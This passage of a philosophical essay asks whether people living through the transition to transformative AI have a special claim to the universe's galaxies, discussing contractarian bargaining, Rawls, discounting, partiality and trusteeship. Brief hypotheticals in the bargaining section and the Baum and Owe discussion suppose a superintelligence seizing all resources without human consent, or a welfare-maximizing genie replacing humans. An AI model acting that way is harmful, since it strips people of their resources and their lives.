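The successors' share in the 100-unit bargain doesn't depend on when they are born. A group of rice farmers alive today could be in the same position. Once machines can do the farmers' work more cheaply, they gain no leverage by withholding their labour. If they also have no weapons and no stake in an AI company, they can't add to the 100 units or destroy any of them, so their share is zero too. But a small country that could destroy 20 units might get the other two groups to give it up to 20 in return for not doing so.

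The theory therefore supports a priority claim for the powerful rather than for living people in general. Under it, most of the 8.2 billion people alive might have no more claim to the galaxies than someone born in the year 3000. The commenter who calls morality a group's invention openly relies on power. A few committed egoists may refuse the pledge to share, and the commenter would ignore them because everyone else outnumbers them and accommodating them would be inconvenient.

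Powerful AI systems could put all of humanity in the farmers' position. If a superintelligence could take all 100 units without human help, it would have no more reason to bargain with the easterners than the easterners have to bargain with the successors. Humans who had used the theory to justify taking everything from the unborn could hardly complain of injustice. They could ask at most for the gentle treatment that Hume recommended for his powerless creatures.

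Rawls rejects this way of settling shares, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He is criticising a 1955 lecture in which the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used bargaining theory to divide playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both played at once than neither did, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing at once. The threat of noise therefore favours Matthew, who gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, the same analysis would let him play as often as he liked. He concludes that something has clearly gone wrong, because the bargain lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

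Gauthier can answer that his proviso supplies one, since it would stop Matthew from profiting by making Luke miserable. This is a good reply in Luke's case, because Luke has something to bargain with once the threats are gone. It helps the farmers much less, because nobody needs them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British philosopher Brian Barry observed that power among people who live at the same time is fairly fluid, whereas the living have permanent power over those who come later. A weak country may grow strong within a century, but nobody born in 3000 can punish someone who died in 2100. Barry denied that a person needs the power to help or harm others to have a claim of justice against them. If he is right, mutual advantage is at best an incomplete theory of justice, because it covers dealings between people of similar strength but not cases in which one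 side is powerless against the other.

A contractarian could reply that those cases call for kindness, not justice. But suppose a company creates a billion digital minds, keeps them in misery and ensures they can never resist. The company has broken no agreement that it would have gained from making. Yet most people would say it has wronged those minds, not just been unkind to them.

### A chain of generations

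Gauthier denies that his theory abandons future people. He points out that generations do not "march on and off the stage of life in a body". People deal with others older and younger than themselves, so when they settle terms with their elders, they have to remember that they will need similar terms from those who come next. This links each generation to the next, into the far future.

*Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius 1999) illustrates the idea with a family. A woman knows that her nephew, who is not yet born, will look after her daughter in old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Unless the woman sets that money aside for him, her daughter will save for her own old age instead of looking after her mother. If her own care would cost more than £10,000, the woman does better by saving for the nephew, even if she dies before he is born.

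Kevin Sauvé objected that if each generation will save only if the previous one did, none will ever start. Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) with a model of an endless game. Arrhenius gives a simpler version, in which everyone lives for 80 years and one person is born every 20 years, so four people are always alive. In each 20-year period they choose whether to cooperate in farming a cornfield. If *x* of them cooperate, each cooperator gets 2*x* units and anyone who cheats gets 2*x* + 3. If nobody cooperates, each gets 3.

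The oldest person always cheats, since nobody can punish them later. The other three cooperate as long as no younger person has cheated, and stop for good if one has. Someone who follows this strategy gets 6 units in each of the first three periods of life and 9 in the last, for a total of 27. Someone who cheats in the first period gets 7 then and 3 in each of the others, for a total of 16. Everyone therefore does better by cooperating until the last period.

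Now suppose the first four people can use a fertiliser that raises the present harvest by half but ruins the soil for ever, starting four periods later. In the last period before the soil fails, nobody has future cooperation to lose, so everybody cheats. People in the period before that foresee this and cheat as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so all four get 3 in the first. Heath concludes that every generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones. Self-interest is enough to rule out the fertiliser, provided people expect later generations to act rationally. He notes that his argument therefore does not rely on a duty to posterity, so the non-identity problem does not arise.

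Arrhenius raises several objections to this elegant result. He distrusts reasoning backwards from the end of a game because it leads to absurd conclusions in some well-known puzzles. His other objections accept the method. If the soil fails for only one period and then recovers, the first four people each gain 3 units straight away, while three of their successors end up with 22 units over their lives instead of 27. The successors' threat to stop cooperating is not credible, because carrying it out would leave them even worse off. One of them would get at most 14 units by cheating just before the soil fails. The damage can last for two generations in this model, or for six in Heath's original, in which eight generations overlap. Each time the soil recovers, the people then alive can use the fertiliser again.

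Permanent damage can also be safe for those who cause it. If the fertiliser leaves future people with harvests barely above the 3 units they would get on their own, they still gain by cooperating. The first generation could even make life without cooperation so terrible that later people have to cooperate to survive.

Heath anticipates part of this objection. He suggests that generations could choose between arrangements by imagining a fair bargain among all of them, and he distinguishes people who would reject any unfair policy from those who would reject only policies that leave them worse off than no cooperation. If future people could be relied on to reject any unfair policy, their ancestors would have to treat them fairly. But Arrhenius sees no reason for self-interested ancestors to expect this, since refusing an unfair deal would only leave future people even worse off. He adds that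 if the imagined bargain alone determines the arrangement, the appeal to self-interest is unnecessary. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner likewise argues in his chapter *A Contract on Future Generations?* that contract theories face fundamental difficulties between generations, where the collective action problem is more severe than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When nobody grows old

Even if the chain protects posterity today, it depends heavily on the old needing the young. Pensions are the standard example. In *Why we need future generations*, Corvino describes the view that workers pay for the retired because they expect the next generation to do the same for them. In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Heath (2025) separates a typical pension into three systems: retirement, the pooling of the risk of living a long time, and the pooling of investment risk. He finds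 that only the retirement system is genuine cooperation between generations.

After the transition, people who no longer age will not need nurses for their old age, and AI will do nearly all the work that pays for pensions, so the young will have little left to withhold. In Arrhenius's family example, the woman would no longer need her daughter's care, so she would have no selfish reason to save £10,000 for her nephew.

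Long lives could also strengthen the chain. Heath's players can cheat safely in their last period, but someone who never grows old may have no last period. A woman who expects to live for a million years will spend most of that time among people born after the transition. They may come to outnumber her by billions to one, so she might be wise to offer them decent terms at the start. How good those terms need to be depends on whether the newcomers could ever take anything from her. Despite their numbers, they will have no power to do so if the first owners also control the machines that do the work and guard the property.

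Cooperation between generations is weakest when one generation can take everything at once. A cornfield yields a little in each period, so people who deplete it still need later generations to cooperate. In Arrhenius's model, the youngest of the first four people gets 27 units over a lifetime of cooperation. If cooperation collapses after the first period, that person still gets 3 units in each of the remaining three. Seizing more than 18 units in the first period would therefore leave that person better off, even if everyone born later refused to cooperate. The oldest person would need to seize only a little more than 9. Someone who acquires 2.4 galaxies and the machines to run them is in much the same position, because later people can punish her only by refusing help she doesn't need.

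### Rawls and the duty to save

Rawls tries to remove bargaining power from the agreement. In his "original position", people choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, their talents or the generation they belong to. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for them. But Rawls finds that the veil fails in one case, saving for the future.

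Under what he calls the "present time of entry" interpretation, the parties know that they all live at the same time, whether that is 1800 or 2100. Nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved for them, so they can favour themselves by agreeing that nobody has a duty to save for posterity. The successors again get zero, even though the theory is meant to stop people from exploiting their advantages. In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen regards this as perhaps the deepest obstacle to a contractualist account of saving.

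Rawls rejects the obvious solution of including every generation in the original position, because an assembly of everyone who will ever live would stretch the imagination too far to be a useful guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such an assembly would not meet the circumstances of justice, since people can't cooperate with, help or harm earlier generations.

In 1971 Rawls instead assumed that the parties care about their descendants, as heads of families do. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* explains that the philosopher Jane English found this unsatisfactory, partly because Rawls had set out to assume as little as possible. The assumption would also give uneven protection after the transition, since heads of families might divide the galaxies among their own descendants and leave nothing for a digital mind that belongs to no family.

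In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls dropped the assumption. The parties must now choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Suppose the governments of 1900 had given every galaxy to their living citizens and those citizens' heirs forever. A woman alive at the transition, not knowing whether she was one of the heirs, would hardly want them to have done so. She therefore can't choose a principle that lets her own generation do the same, even though nobody born later can threaten her.

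Critics object that Rawls's revision ignores the perspective of the first generation, which has to save even though nobody saved for it. Picchio argues that this is no longer a concern once the parties' reasoning is properly spelled out. The people alive at the transition might still compare themselves to a first generation, because nobody before them could have used the galaxies. But a poor first generation has to go without things it badly needs, while the people at the transition would only have to leave some galaxies unclaimed.

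How much the living must leave is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls requires real saving only until just institutions are secure. After that, each generation must preserve those institutions and should also pass on at least the equivalent of what it received. Rawls thinks a just society does not need great wealth, which can even become a hindrance. The living could keep most of the universe if they owe future people only the means to keep their institutions just, but very little if they must pass on the equivalent of what they received and that includes an unclaimed universe. Rawls mostly assumed that the number of people stays constant, so he offers little guidance on what to leave for a population many times larger.

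Some readers think Rawls should never have tried to solve the problem of how much each generation should save for later ones. Pomona College's *Rawls's informal presentation* (2012), a set of lecture notes, argues that a poorer generation does no injustice by refusing to save for a wealthier one, and that people will save anyway because they care about their descendants. This argument is reasonable for railways and factories, as long as later generations can expect to be richer. It fails for a generation that claims every galaxy, because that generation would be far richer than its successors and would have made them poor by taking so much.

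## The objection that date of birth is morally arbitrary

Rawls hides people's generation from them so that they cannot favour it. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion without imagining any agreement, because they think a date of birth is the wrong kind of reason for giving someone more. Their argument against priority for the living has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody earns their date of birth.
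2. What a person has not earned cannot give them a greater claim to resources than other people have.
3. Therefore, being alive at the transition gives nobody a greater claim to the endowment.

The first premise is hard to deny. A woman born in 1990 did no more to deserve that date than a woman who will be born in 2990. A few cases are marginal, such as a man of 75 who gives up smoking and so lives to see the transition. He has partly earned his place among the living, but that is hardly enough to justify giving him a galaxy.

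The second premise needs more support. The political philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time makes them neither more deserving nor more needy, so it cannot raise or lower their moral status. Mogensen quotes him at length in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*.

### Temporal neutrality

Barrett and Schmidt explain temporal neutrality in *Longtermist political philosophy* by noting that most people now think a person's welfare matters equally whatever their race, gender, class or location, and that arguably the same is true of when they live. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already taken this position in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He made an exception only for uncertainty, since people know less about how their actions will affect posterity, or whether posterity will exist.

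Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, applied the principle to economics in 1928, when he calculated how much of its income a nation should save. He called it ethically indefensible to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and blamed the habit on a weak imagination. Economists still use a formula named after him:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate, the lowest return that justifies giving up consumption today for consumption later. Consumption grows at rate *g*, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. The rate of pure time preference, *δ*, reduces the weight of later people's well-being merely because it comes later. Temporal neutrality requires *δ* to be zero but is compatible with the *ηg* term.

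Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, so that people a century from now are about seven times richer. If *η* is 1, an extra pound does them about one-seventh as much good as it would do someone today. That is a reason to give the pound to someone today, but it depends on wealth rather than date of birth, and would equally favour giving the pound to a poor man over his rich neighbour.

Uncertainty is just as easy to confuse with time preference. In his work on climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern set *δ* at 0.1% a year, only to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct. His critic William Nordhaus set it at 1.5%. Stern's rate reduces the weight of a harm a century from now by about 10%, and Nordhaus's by 77%, which helps explain why they disagreed sharply about how fast to cut emissions.

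In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argue that people should directly count each reason for giving the future less weight, because none of these reasons varies reliably with time. They ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. If Cleopatra had applied Nordhaus's discount rate to deaths, one death in her time would have outweighed nearly 20 trillion today, far more than all the people who have ever lived.

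Pure time preference also discriminates among people who are already alive. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, claims to have a knockdown argument against any utilitarianism that discounts future well-being, and its title suggests that the argument concerns people living now. A girl of five will be 65 in sixty years. If well-being is discounted at 1.5% a year, a good year of her life at 65 counts for about two-fifths as much as a good year now for a man of 65. Someone who wants to treat all living people equally can't accept this difference.

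Neither the prospect that future people will be richer nor the risk that they will never exist is a clear reason to favour the living when dividing up galaxies. Future people will be richer only if the living leave them enough resources. The risk of extinction may also have fallen by the time galaxies are divided up, since much of it comes from the transition to transformative AI.

Bostrom notes that utilitarians may have to compromise on temporal neutrality if present actions could affect infinitely many people. But this problem comes from adding up well-being across an endless future, and it gives no reason to prefer people born in 1990 to people born in 2990.

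### Good luck in being born early

Luck egalitarians apply the second premise to inequality in general. They think it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson published influential versions of this view in 1989. Cohen wanted to remove disadvantages that people are not responsible for having, while Arneson wanted people to have equal opportunities for welfare, so that any remaining differences would come from how they used them.

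If the living kept every galaxy, a woman born in 3000 would be poor because of a decision made before she existed. Luck egalitarians such as Cohen and Arneson would object. But suppose she and a woman born in 1990 each received ten stars, and the woman born in 3000 gambled hers away. Luck egalitarians would let the other woman keep her ten, because the difference would then come from a choice.

Being born early has usually been bad luck. Most people in 1300 were much poorer than people today, and nobody can help them now. This is a problem for the view that equality is good in itself. *Egalitarianism across Generations* (Schmidt 2024) argues that this view has counterintuitive results between generations. If people in 3000 live very well, they will be far better off than medieval peasants were, and an egalitarian who counts everyone who ever lives has to regard that gap as a bad feature of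 their prosperity. It seems more reasonable to worry about whether anyone in 3000 has too little than about how much more they have than medieval peasants did.

### What impartial theories would give the living

People who agree that birth dates are arbitrary can still disagree completely about who should get what. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between a living woman and a digital mind that will exist later. The woman gets one unit of well-being from each unit of resources, and the digital mind gets four. (Whether digital minds really would use resources more efficiently than humans is a separate matter.)

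| Rule | Woman's resources | Digital mind's resources | Woman's well-being | Digital mind's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total well-being | 0 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Mild priority to the worse off | 20 | 80 | 20 | 320 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Strong priority to the worse off | 67 | 33 | 67 | 133 |
| Equal well-being | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| At least 10 units of well-being each | 10 or more | 2.5 or more | 10 or more | 10 or more |

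Total utilitarians don't object to the woman's date of birth, but they would give everything to whoever turns it into the most well-being, whether or not that includes her. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that can rearrange all the matter within reach but cannot do its own moral reasoning. If humans asked it to maximise welfare, it might replace them with something better at producing or experiencing welfare. Baum and Owe reject favouritism towards the human species, but they point out that the difficulty is largely about killing whoever exists when the choice arises, not about species. They would spare Earth and its surroundings, which would reduce total welfare very little.

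Concern for the poorest does not change total utilitarianism's conclusions much. Southan (2022) explains in *Summary*, a digest of another of Mogensen's papers, that utilitarians seem to owe more to the far future than to people who are badly off now. A total utilitarian might therefore leave a starving man hungry if the money for his food could slightly improve the prospects of enough people in the year 3000.

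Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. In the table, the mild version adds up the square roots of people's well-being, and the strong version minimises the sum of the reciprocals. Under the strong version, the woman gets two-thirds of the resources because she uses them so poorly. But her share shrinks as the population grows. With 99 digital minds instead of one, the mild version would give her about a quarter of a unit.

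Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and many of them do not mind what happens to the remainder. The minimum each person should have stays the same as more people arrive, but there may not be enough resources to provide it to everyone. With 100 units, the woman and up to 36 digital minds can reach the threshold of 10. With 99 minds, some would fall short, so a sufficientarian would want to limit how many people come into existence, or would have to decide who goes without.

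Equal division is easiest to apply when the resource is uniform and perfectly divisible, like the manna that Adam and Ben share in *On Environmental Justice, Part II*. Stars differ in size, brightness and distance, but an average gives a rough idea of each person's share.

Ord's 20 billion galaxies hold 2 × 10²¹ stars if each galaxy has 100 billion. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) arrives at 10²⁴ future people by supposing that humanity settles a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars, with a population like Earth's around each. Dividing the stars equally among that many people would give each person 0.002 stars. The 8.2 billion people alive today would together receive about 16 million stars, less than 0.02% of the number in the Milky Way.

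This share is tiny compared with 2.4 galaxies but huge compared with anything people have now. Someone who held 0.002 of a star like the Sun would have nearly 40 billion times as much power as all of humanity uses today.

Each person's share of the stars also depends on how many people there will be. If the rest of the reachable universe became as densely populated as MacAskill's thousandth of one galaxy, the share would fall to about 10⁻¹⁶ of a star. Barrett and Schmidt mention a cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, which would give each person 20 million stars. An impartial division therefore depends on a prior decision about how many people to create.

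### Whether the argument proves too much

Being born at all is just as unearned as being born in 1990. If unearned facts could not support any claim, nobody would have a claim to anything, and a hungry child would have no right to bread. The second premise avoids this result because it concerns only greater claims. People do not have to earn an equal share, because equal shares are the default when nobody has a good reason for taking more.

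But the premise still seems too broad. A man did nothing to earn his two healthy kidneys, but hardly anyone thinks that a woman who lost hers to illness, through no fault of her own, has an equal claim to them. Defenders of the argument could limit the premise to things that nobody made and that are not part of anyone's body. Galaxies meet both conditions, so the narrower premise still counts against priority for the living.

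Norway's oil is a difficult case for the view that an accident of birth cannot give anyone a special claim. Norwegians did not make the oil under the North Sea or earn their birth beside it, yet most people accept that they may keep the proceeds. A consistent impartialist has to say that Norwegians have, in principle, no better claim to the oil than anyone else, and that national ownership is at most a useful convention. Many people would rather give up the impartialist's premise. They could then accept that the living have a special claim to the galaxies, but they would need to explain why being born early resembles being born in Norway. One difference is that Norwegian institutions already control the oil and use it to support Norwegians, while nobody controls other galaxies.

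Robert Nozick's criticism of Rawls offers the living a more promising reply. Nozick denies that whatever makes a person deserving must itself be deserved "all the way down". A pianist did not earn her talent, but she may still deserve applause for her playing. Similarly, living people might deserve something for what they do with the period in which they happen to live. This reply defends claims based on work or sacrifice, but not a claim based only on being alive at the time, because that claim does not rest on anything the person did.

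### Claims from risk

The argument from risk survives for a similar reason. A careless driver who hits a pedestrian owes him damages, even though the pedestrian was on the crossing by chance. Living people likewise face the transition because of when they were born, but the danger that others imposed on them is what entitles them to compensation.

Temporal neutrality supports a claim to compensation for being put at risk, provided that everyone can make it, whenever they live. If a laboratory in the year 3000 exposes its contemporaries to a 10% chance of death, those people should have the same right to compensation as people whom AI companies endanger in 2030, because the right depends on the risk and who caused it, not on the date.

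Luck egalitarians could reasonably add to each living person's equal share enough extra years to make the gamble fair. Bearing a grave risk is bad luck, which they would count against the good luck of living to see the transition's benefits. Much more than that would make the living better off than future people merely because they were alive at a dangerous time, which is the kind of advantage luck egalitarians object to.

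### Favouring one's own generation

Under an impartial theory, how things should go does not depend on anyone's point of view. But people favour their own children and friends, and few think this wrongs strangers. Perhaps it is also permissible for living people to favour one another without believing that future people matter less.

Lange (2023), in *Partiality Asymmetries and Morality's Harmonious Propensity*, distinguishes philosophers who think such partiality is merely permissible from those who think morality sometimes requires it. Samuel Scheffler takes the first view in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He proposes a prerogative that lets each person give their own interests more weight than an impartial theory would, up to a limit.

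Suppose the prerogative lets people weigh their own gains up to a thousand times as heavily as other people's, which is a very generous limit. Bostrom estimates that a star could support 10 billion people, so a woman could permissibly keep one for herself only if she gained at least as much from it as 10 million of them would. She could gain that much only if she could turn an entire star into well-being for herself.

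Shelly Kagan, whose 1989 book Lange describes as an extensive critique, doubts that there are any such permissions. One of his objections to Scheffler is that such a prerogative would allow people to harm others for their own benefit, not merely to decline to help them. This matters for the endowment because taking a galaxy that future people would otherwise have used may be closer to harming them than to declining to help them.

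Mogensen gives the most careful defence of favouring nearer generations. He answers Caney by observing that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Parents may likewise care more about their children than about strangers, and somewhat more about their grandchildren, with the extra concern shrinking in each later generation. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship. Time matters only because relatives further in the future are usually more distantly related. He understands kinship broadly, as whatever makes family members special to one another, so it need not be genetic.

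The extra concern fades, but it cannot fall below what people owe to strangers. A descendant born in 500 years should not count for less than an unrelated person alive today. A constant rate of 1.5% a year conflicts with this rule, because over 500 years it would reduce the descendant's weight to 1/1,710. People could keep both only if they valued a gain to one of their own group more than the same gain to each of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would take excessive clan loyalty. He suggests the weight should never drop below 1/500. At 1.5% a year, it would reach that level after about 420 years and stay there for the billions of years that followed.

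Even this minimum makes little difference to who gets the universe. Suppose each living person counts 500 times as much as each of the 10²⁴ future people, and that every doubling of a person's resources does them the same amount of good. The best division then gives each living person 500 times as much as a future person, so each living person gets one star instead of 0.002 of a star. That is a priority claim, but it is 240 billion times smaller than a claim to 2.4 galaxies.

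Mogensen's view also faces the difficulty that any one person's descendants will be a minority of future people. He suggests that the reasons for partiality may belong to humanity as a group. In his example, Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning beside a stranger, Zoya. The two mothers can save any two of the three, but only by acting together. Nadezhda has no reason to prefer Kasei to Zoya, and Hiroko has none to prefer Nikki to Zoya, but together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, the world community as a whole might care most about the next generation, all of whom are somebody's children.

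It is less clear who counts as a child after the transition. A digital mind that a couple raise as their daughter might qualify, because Mogensen understands kinship broadly. A trillion digital minds that a company copies from a template probably would not, although people would still owe them the concern due to strangers.

Kinship does not separate living people from future people. A baby born after the transition is a future person, and her parents' partiality towards her is a reason to leave her some galaxies. Having lived through the same historical moment would be a tie that fits living people better, as soldiers may feel a bond because they fought in the same war. Mogensen finds this plausible but very weak. He also thinks that people are permitted, but never required, to put their own welfare ahead of their descendants', so a generation that gave away nearly everything would do nothing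 wrong.

Long lives create another difficulty for Mogensen's defence. A discount rate that declines over time can lead a society to abandon its earlier plans. He replies that a society, unlike a person, need not be consistent over time, because it consists of completely different people at different times. If the people who draw up a plan for the galaxies are still alive in a million years, they cannot use that reply.

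Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that moral concern should decline with time. Besides special duties, they appeal to equality and to the fact that future people's existence depends on present choices. Their case is broader than Mogensen's, but a defender of the living would still have to show that concern declines steeply enough to matter given how many future people there are. If there are 10²⁴, each one's weight would have to fall to about one 100-trillionth of a living person's for the two groups to count equally.

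### Power and responsibility at the hinge of history

Some people who reject every special claim for the living still think the living are special, because what they do may affect everyone who comes after them. Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". If he was right, living people seem to have unusual responsibilities, but this doesn't seem to entitle them to unusual rewards. A doctor who happens to be on duty when a bus crashes has more work to do than her colleagues, but she has no greater claim to the medicine. She may deserve overtime pay, and people who manage the transition to transformative AI well may deserve some equivalent, but that would be much less than a prior claim to the universe.

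The responsibility would also be very uneven. MacAskill measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it for later. He observes that a farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that might make the present so important. Influence in this sense also depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it would not have been influential.

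There are two main reasons to think the present might be the hinge of history. One is that humanity can now destroy itself but does not yet have the wisdom or the distant settlements that would make it safe. The other is that advanced AI may soon let whoever controls it fix their values permanently. MacAskill argues that people should nevertheless doubt that they are among the most influential who will ever live.

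MacAskill begins with the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential people ever. If there will be 10²⁴ people, that chance is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only 100 trillion people, it is one in 100 million. To raise someone's chance from there to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about 10 million times as likely if they were among that million as if they weren't. A typical positive result from a medical trial is about three times as likely if the claim being tested is true. MacAskill thinks people who believe they live at the most influential time in history are more likely to be mistaken than right. He cites Li Si, a minister in ancient China who urged his king to conquer the rival states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

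He also argues from the past. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of the risks that might end humanity, and regarded slavery as natural. Money he had set aside for doing good would have achieved more in the hands of people today. If knowledge and morality continue to improve, people in a few centuries will probably be better placed to do good than anyone now alive.

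MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual in some respects. Humanity still lives on a single planet, where one group can influence everyone else. Economic growth is also too fast to last. If it continued at just 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. These facts could make the next few thousand years important, but he does not think they single out people alive now.

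Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has changed the question. Parfit thought the present was critical because humanity might not survive it, while MacAskill assumes an enormous future population. If there is a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the odds that someone alive today is among the million most influential people from now on are at least 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion.

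He also finds the comparison with 1600 unclear. MacAskill excludes investment from influence, and counts time spent recruiting new altruists as investment. Yet he suggests that people in the past might have been influential because they could shape religious values, and it is hard to see why shaping values should count as influence if recruiting altruists does not. Everything people do today depends on what earlier people left them, so where MacAskill draws this line could change the result of the comparison.

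MacAskill has since moved towards Parfit's view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from the details of a situation had predicted COVID-19, solar power and AI better than those who relied on long-run averages. He added that investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They list a race to grab resources beyond Earth among the resulting challenges.

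The debate matters more for when resources should be used than for who owns them. People who care about everyone equally should use their resources now to make the future go well if the present is the hinge of history, and otherwise should generally pass them on to later people who can use them better. MacAskill calculates that money invested at 5% a year would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Waiting does not increase the number of galaxies, but so few become unreachable in 200 years that it would still be worthwhile if later people would make better decisions about the rest.

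## Holding cosmic resources in trust

If later people would make better decisions about the galaxies, someone has to look after the galaxies in the meantime. Living people could do this as trustees, without owning them. A trustee controls resources on behalf of others, has duties to them, and faces limits on using the resources personally. Trustees can have almost as much power over a fortune as an owner, so people who favour trusteeship can accept that the living will control the galaxies and still deny that the living own them.

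### How a trust works

In a private trust, a settlor hands property to a trustee, who manages it for beneficiaries. Suppose a man leaves £1 million in shares to his solicitor in trust. His widow, Ruth, gets the income for life, and when she dies the capital goes to their grandchildren, including any who are not yet born. The solicitor legally owns the shares and can sell them to buy others, but he can't spend the money on himself.

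The trustee owes the family care and loyalty. Care means managing the money as a sensible person would manage it for somebody else, and loyalty means not using his position for his own benefit. He must also be even-handed, so he can't favor Ruth by buying shares that pay large dividends now but will be worthless by the time the grandchildren get them. If he breaks these duties, the family can take him to court, and a judge can appoint someone to represent the unborn.

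English courts have strictly enforced trustees' duty of loyalty since *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The judge made him hand it over, even though the child could not have got it directly. If trustees could keep such leases, they would have little reason to try hard on a child's behalf. Likewise, if living people are trustees for future people, they can't justify taking the galaxies for themselves on the grounds that future people are in no position to take them.

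It is unclear how the living would become trustees, because only an owner can put property in trust, and nobody has owned the galaxies. If living people declared the trust, they would seem to be claiming ownership first, and they could write its terms to suit themselves. The law sometimes imposes a trust that nobody intended, for example on someone who knowingly receives stolen trust money. Advocates of a cosmic trust need a similar principle, that anyone who controls something to which others have an equal claim must hold it for them. That principle covers future people only if they have an equal claim, so advocates still need the argument for temporal neutrality.

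### The earth in usufruct

An older legal idea, the usufruct of Roman law, covers what the living may use. It is a right to use someone else's property and take its fruits without damaging the property itself. A woman with a usufruct of an orchard can eat the apples but can't sell the trees for timber.

Thomas Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), took it to be self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no rights over it. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* considers the letter the most succinct and systematic treatment of the subject by any American founder. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls the idea a cliché of the period, which writers on natural law had been repeating since at least the seventeenth century.

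Jefferson was mainly worried about debt. If a man could bind his land to pay debts after his death, he might "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come". Jefferson used a French table of deaths by age to work out how long a nation could borrow for. Half the adults alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution could bind a nation for longer.

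In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison objected that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. If they also benefit from improvements made by the dead, they owe something in return, as long as the debt is no larger than the benefit. He added that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, serve the unborn as well as the living, and that the United States' debt at the time was perhaps mainly for the benefit of posterity.

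Together, the two letters support a limited claim for the living. Other galaxies are in their natural state, so under Jefferson's principle each generation may use them without using them up. Under Madison's principle, the living could also claim compensation from future people for AI and the probes, up to the amount those people gain from having them. If later generations would have developed the same technology within a century, that gain is about 300 galaxies, the number saved by starting earlier.

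Jefferson's limit of 19 years depends on how quickly people die. Bostrom supposes that after a successful transition about one person in 1,400 would die each year. At that rate, half of the adults alive on a given day would still be alive 970 years later, so Jefferson's limit would rise to 970 years. If nobody died, there would be no limit. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that Jefferson's argument would not apply to an immortal generation. MacAskill suspects that over long enough periods people should treat their own future selves as different people. On that view, a person alive at the transition would be a trustee for her own self a million years later, as well as for everyone born since the transition.

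### Weiss's three duties

The modern version of the idea comes from environmental law. Edith Brown Weiss (1984), in *The Planetary Trust*, used the law of trusts to argue that each generation holds the earth for all the others. Each is a trustee for those who come later, and also a beneficiary with a right to use what it inherits. United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity* sets out three duties under this theory:

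- Conservation of options requires each generation to keep natural and cultural resources diverse, so that its successors can solve their own problems and follow their own values.
- Conservation of quality requires it to leave the planet in no worse condition than it received it.
- Conservation of access requires it to give its own members fair access to what they have inherited, and to preserve that access for later generations.

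Quality and options can change independently. A trustee who holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company could lower the fund's quality without changing its diversity by swapping them for shares in worse companies of the same kinds. If he put everything into one oil company instead, the fund might keep its value but would lose its diversity. Likewise, people could keep every galaxy in excellent condition and still leave their successors few options by sending copies of the same society to all of them.

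The duty of access rules out exclusive ownership. If living people and their heirs owned every galaxy, later generations could inherit a universe rich in resources but have no right to use any of them. The duty also protects poor people alive today, because each generation has to help its own members who are too poor to use their inheritance.

The duty to preserve quality is the hardest to apply, because even a trustee who uses nothing passes on less than she received. Unlike a river, which stays clean if nobody pollutes it, stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses them, and the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A sensible version of the duty would require the living to leave at least as much as would have remained if they had taken nothing.

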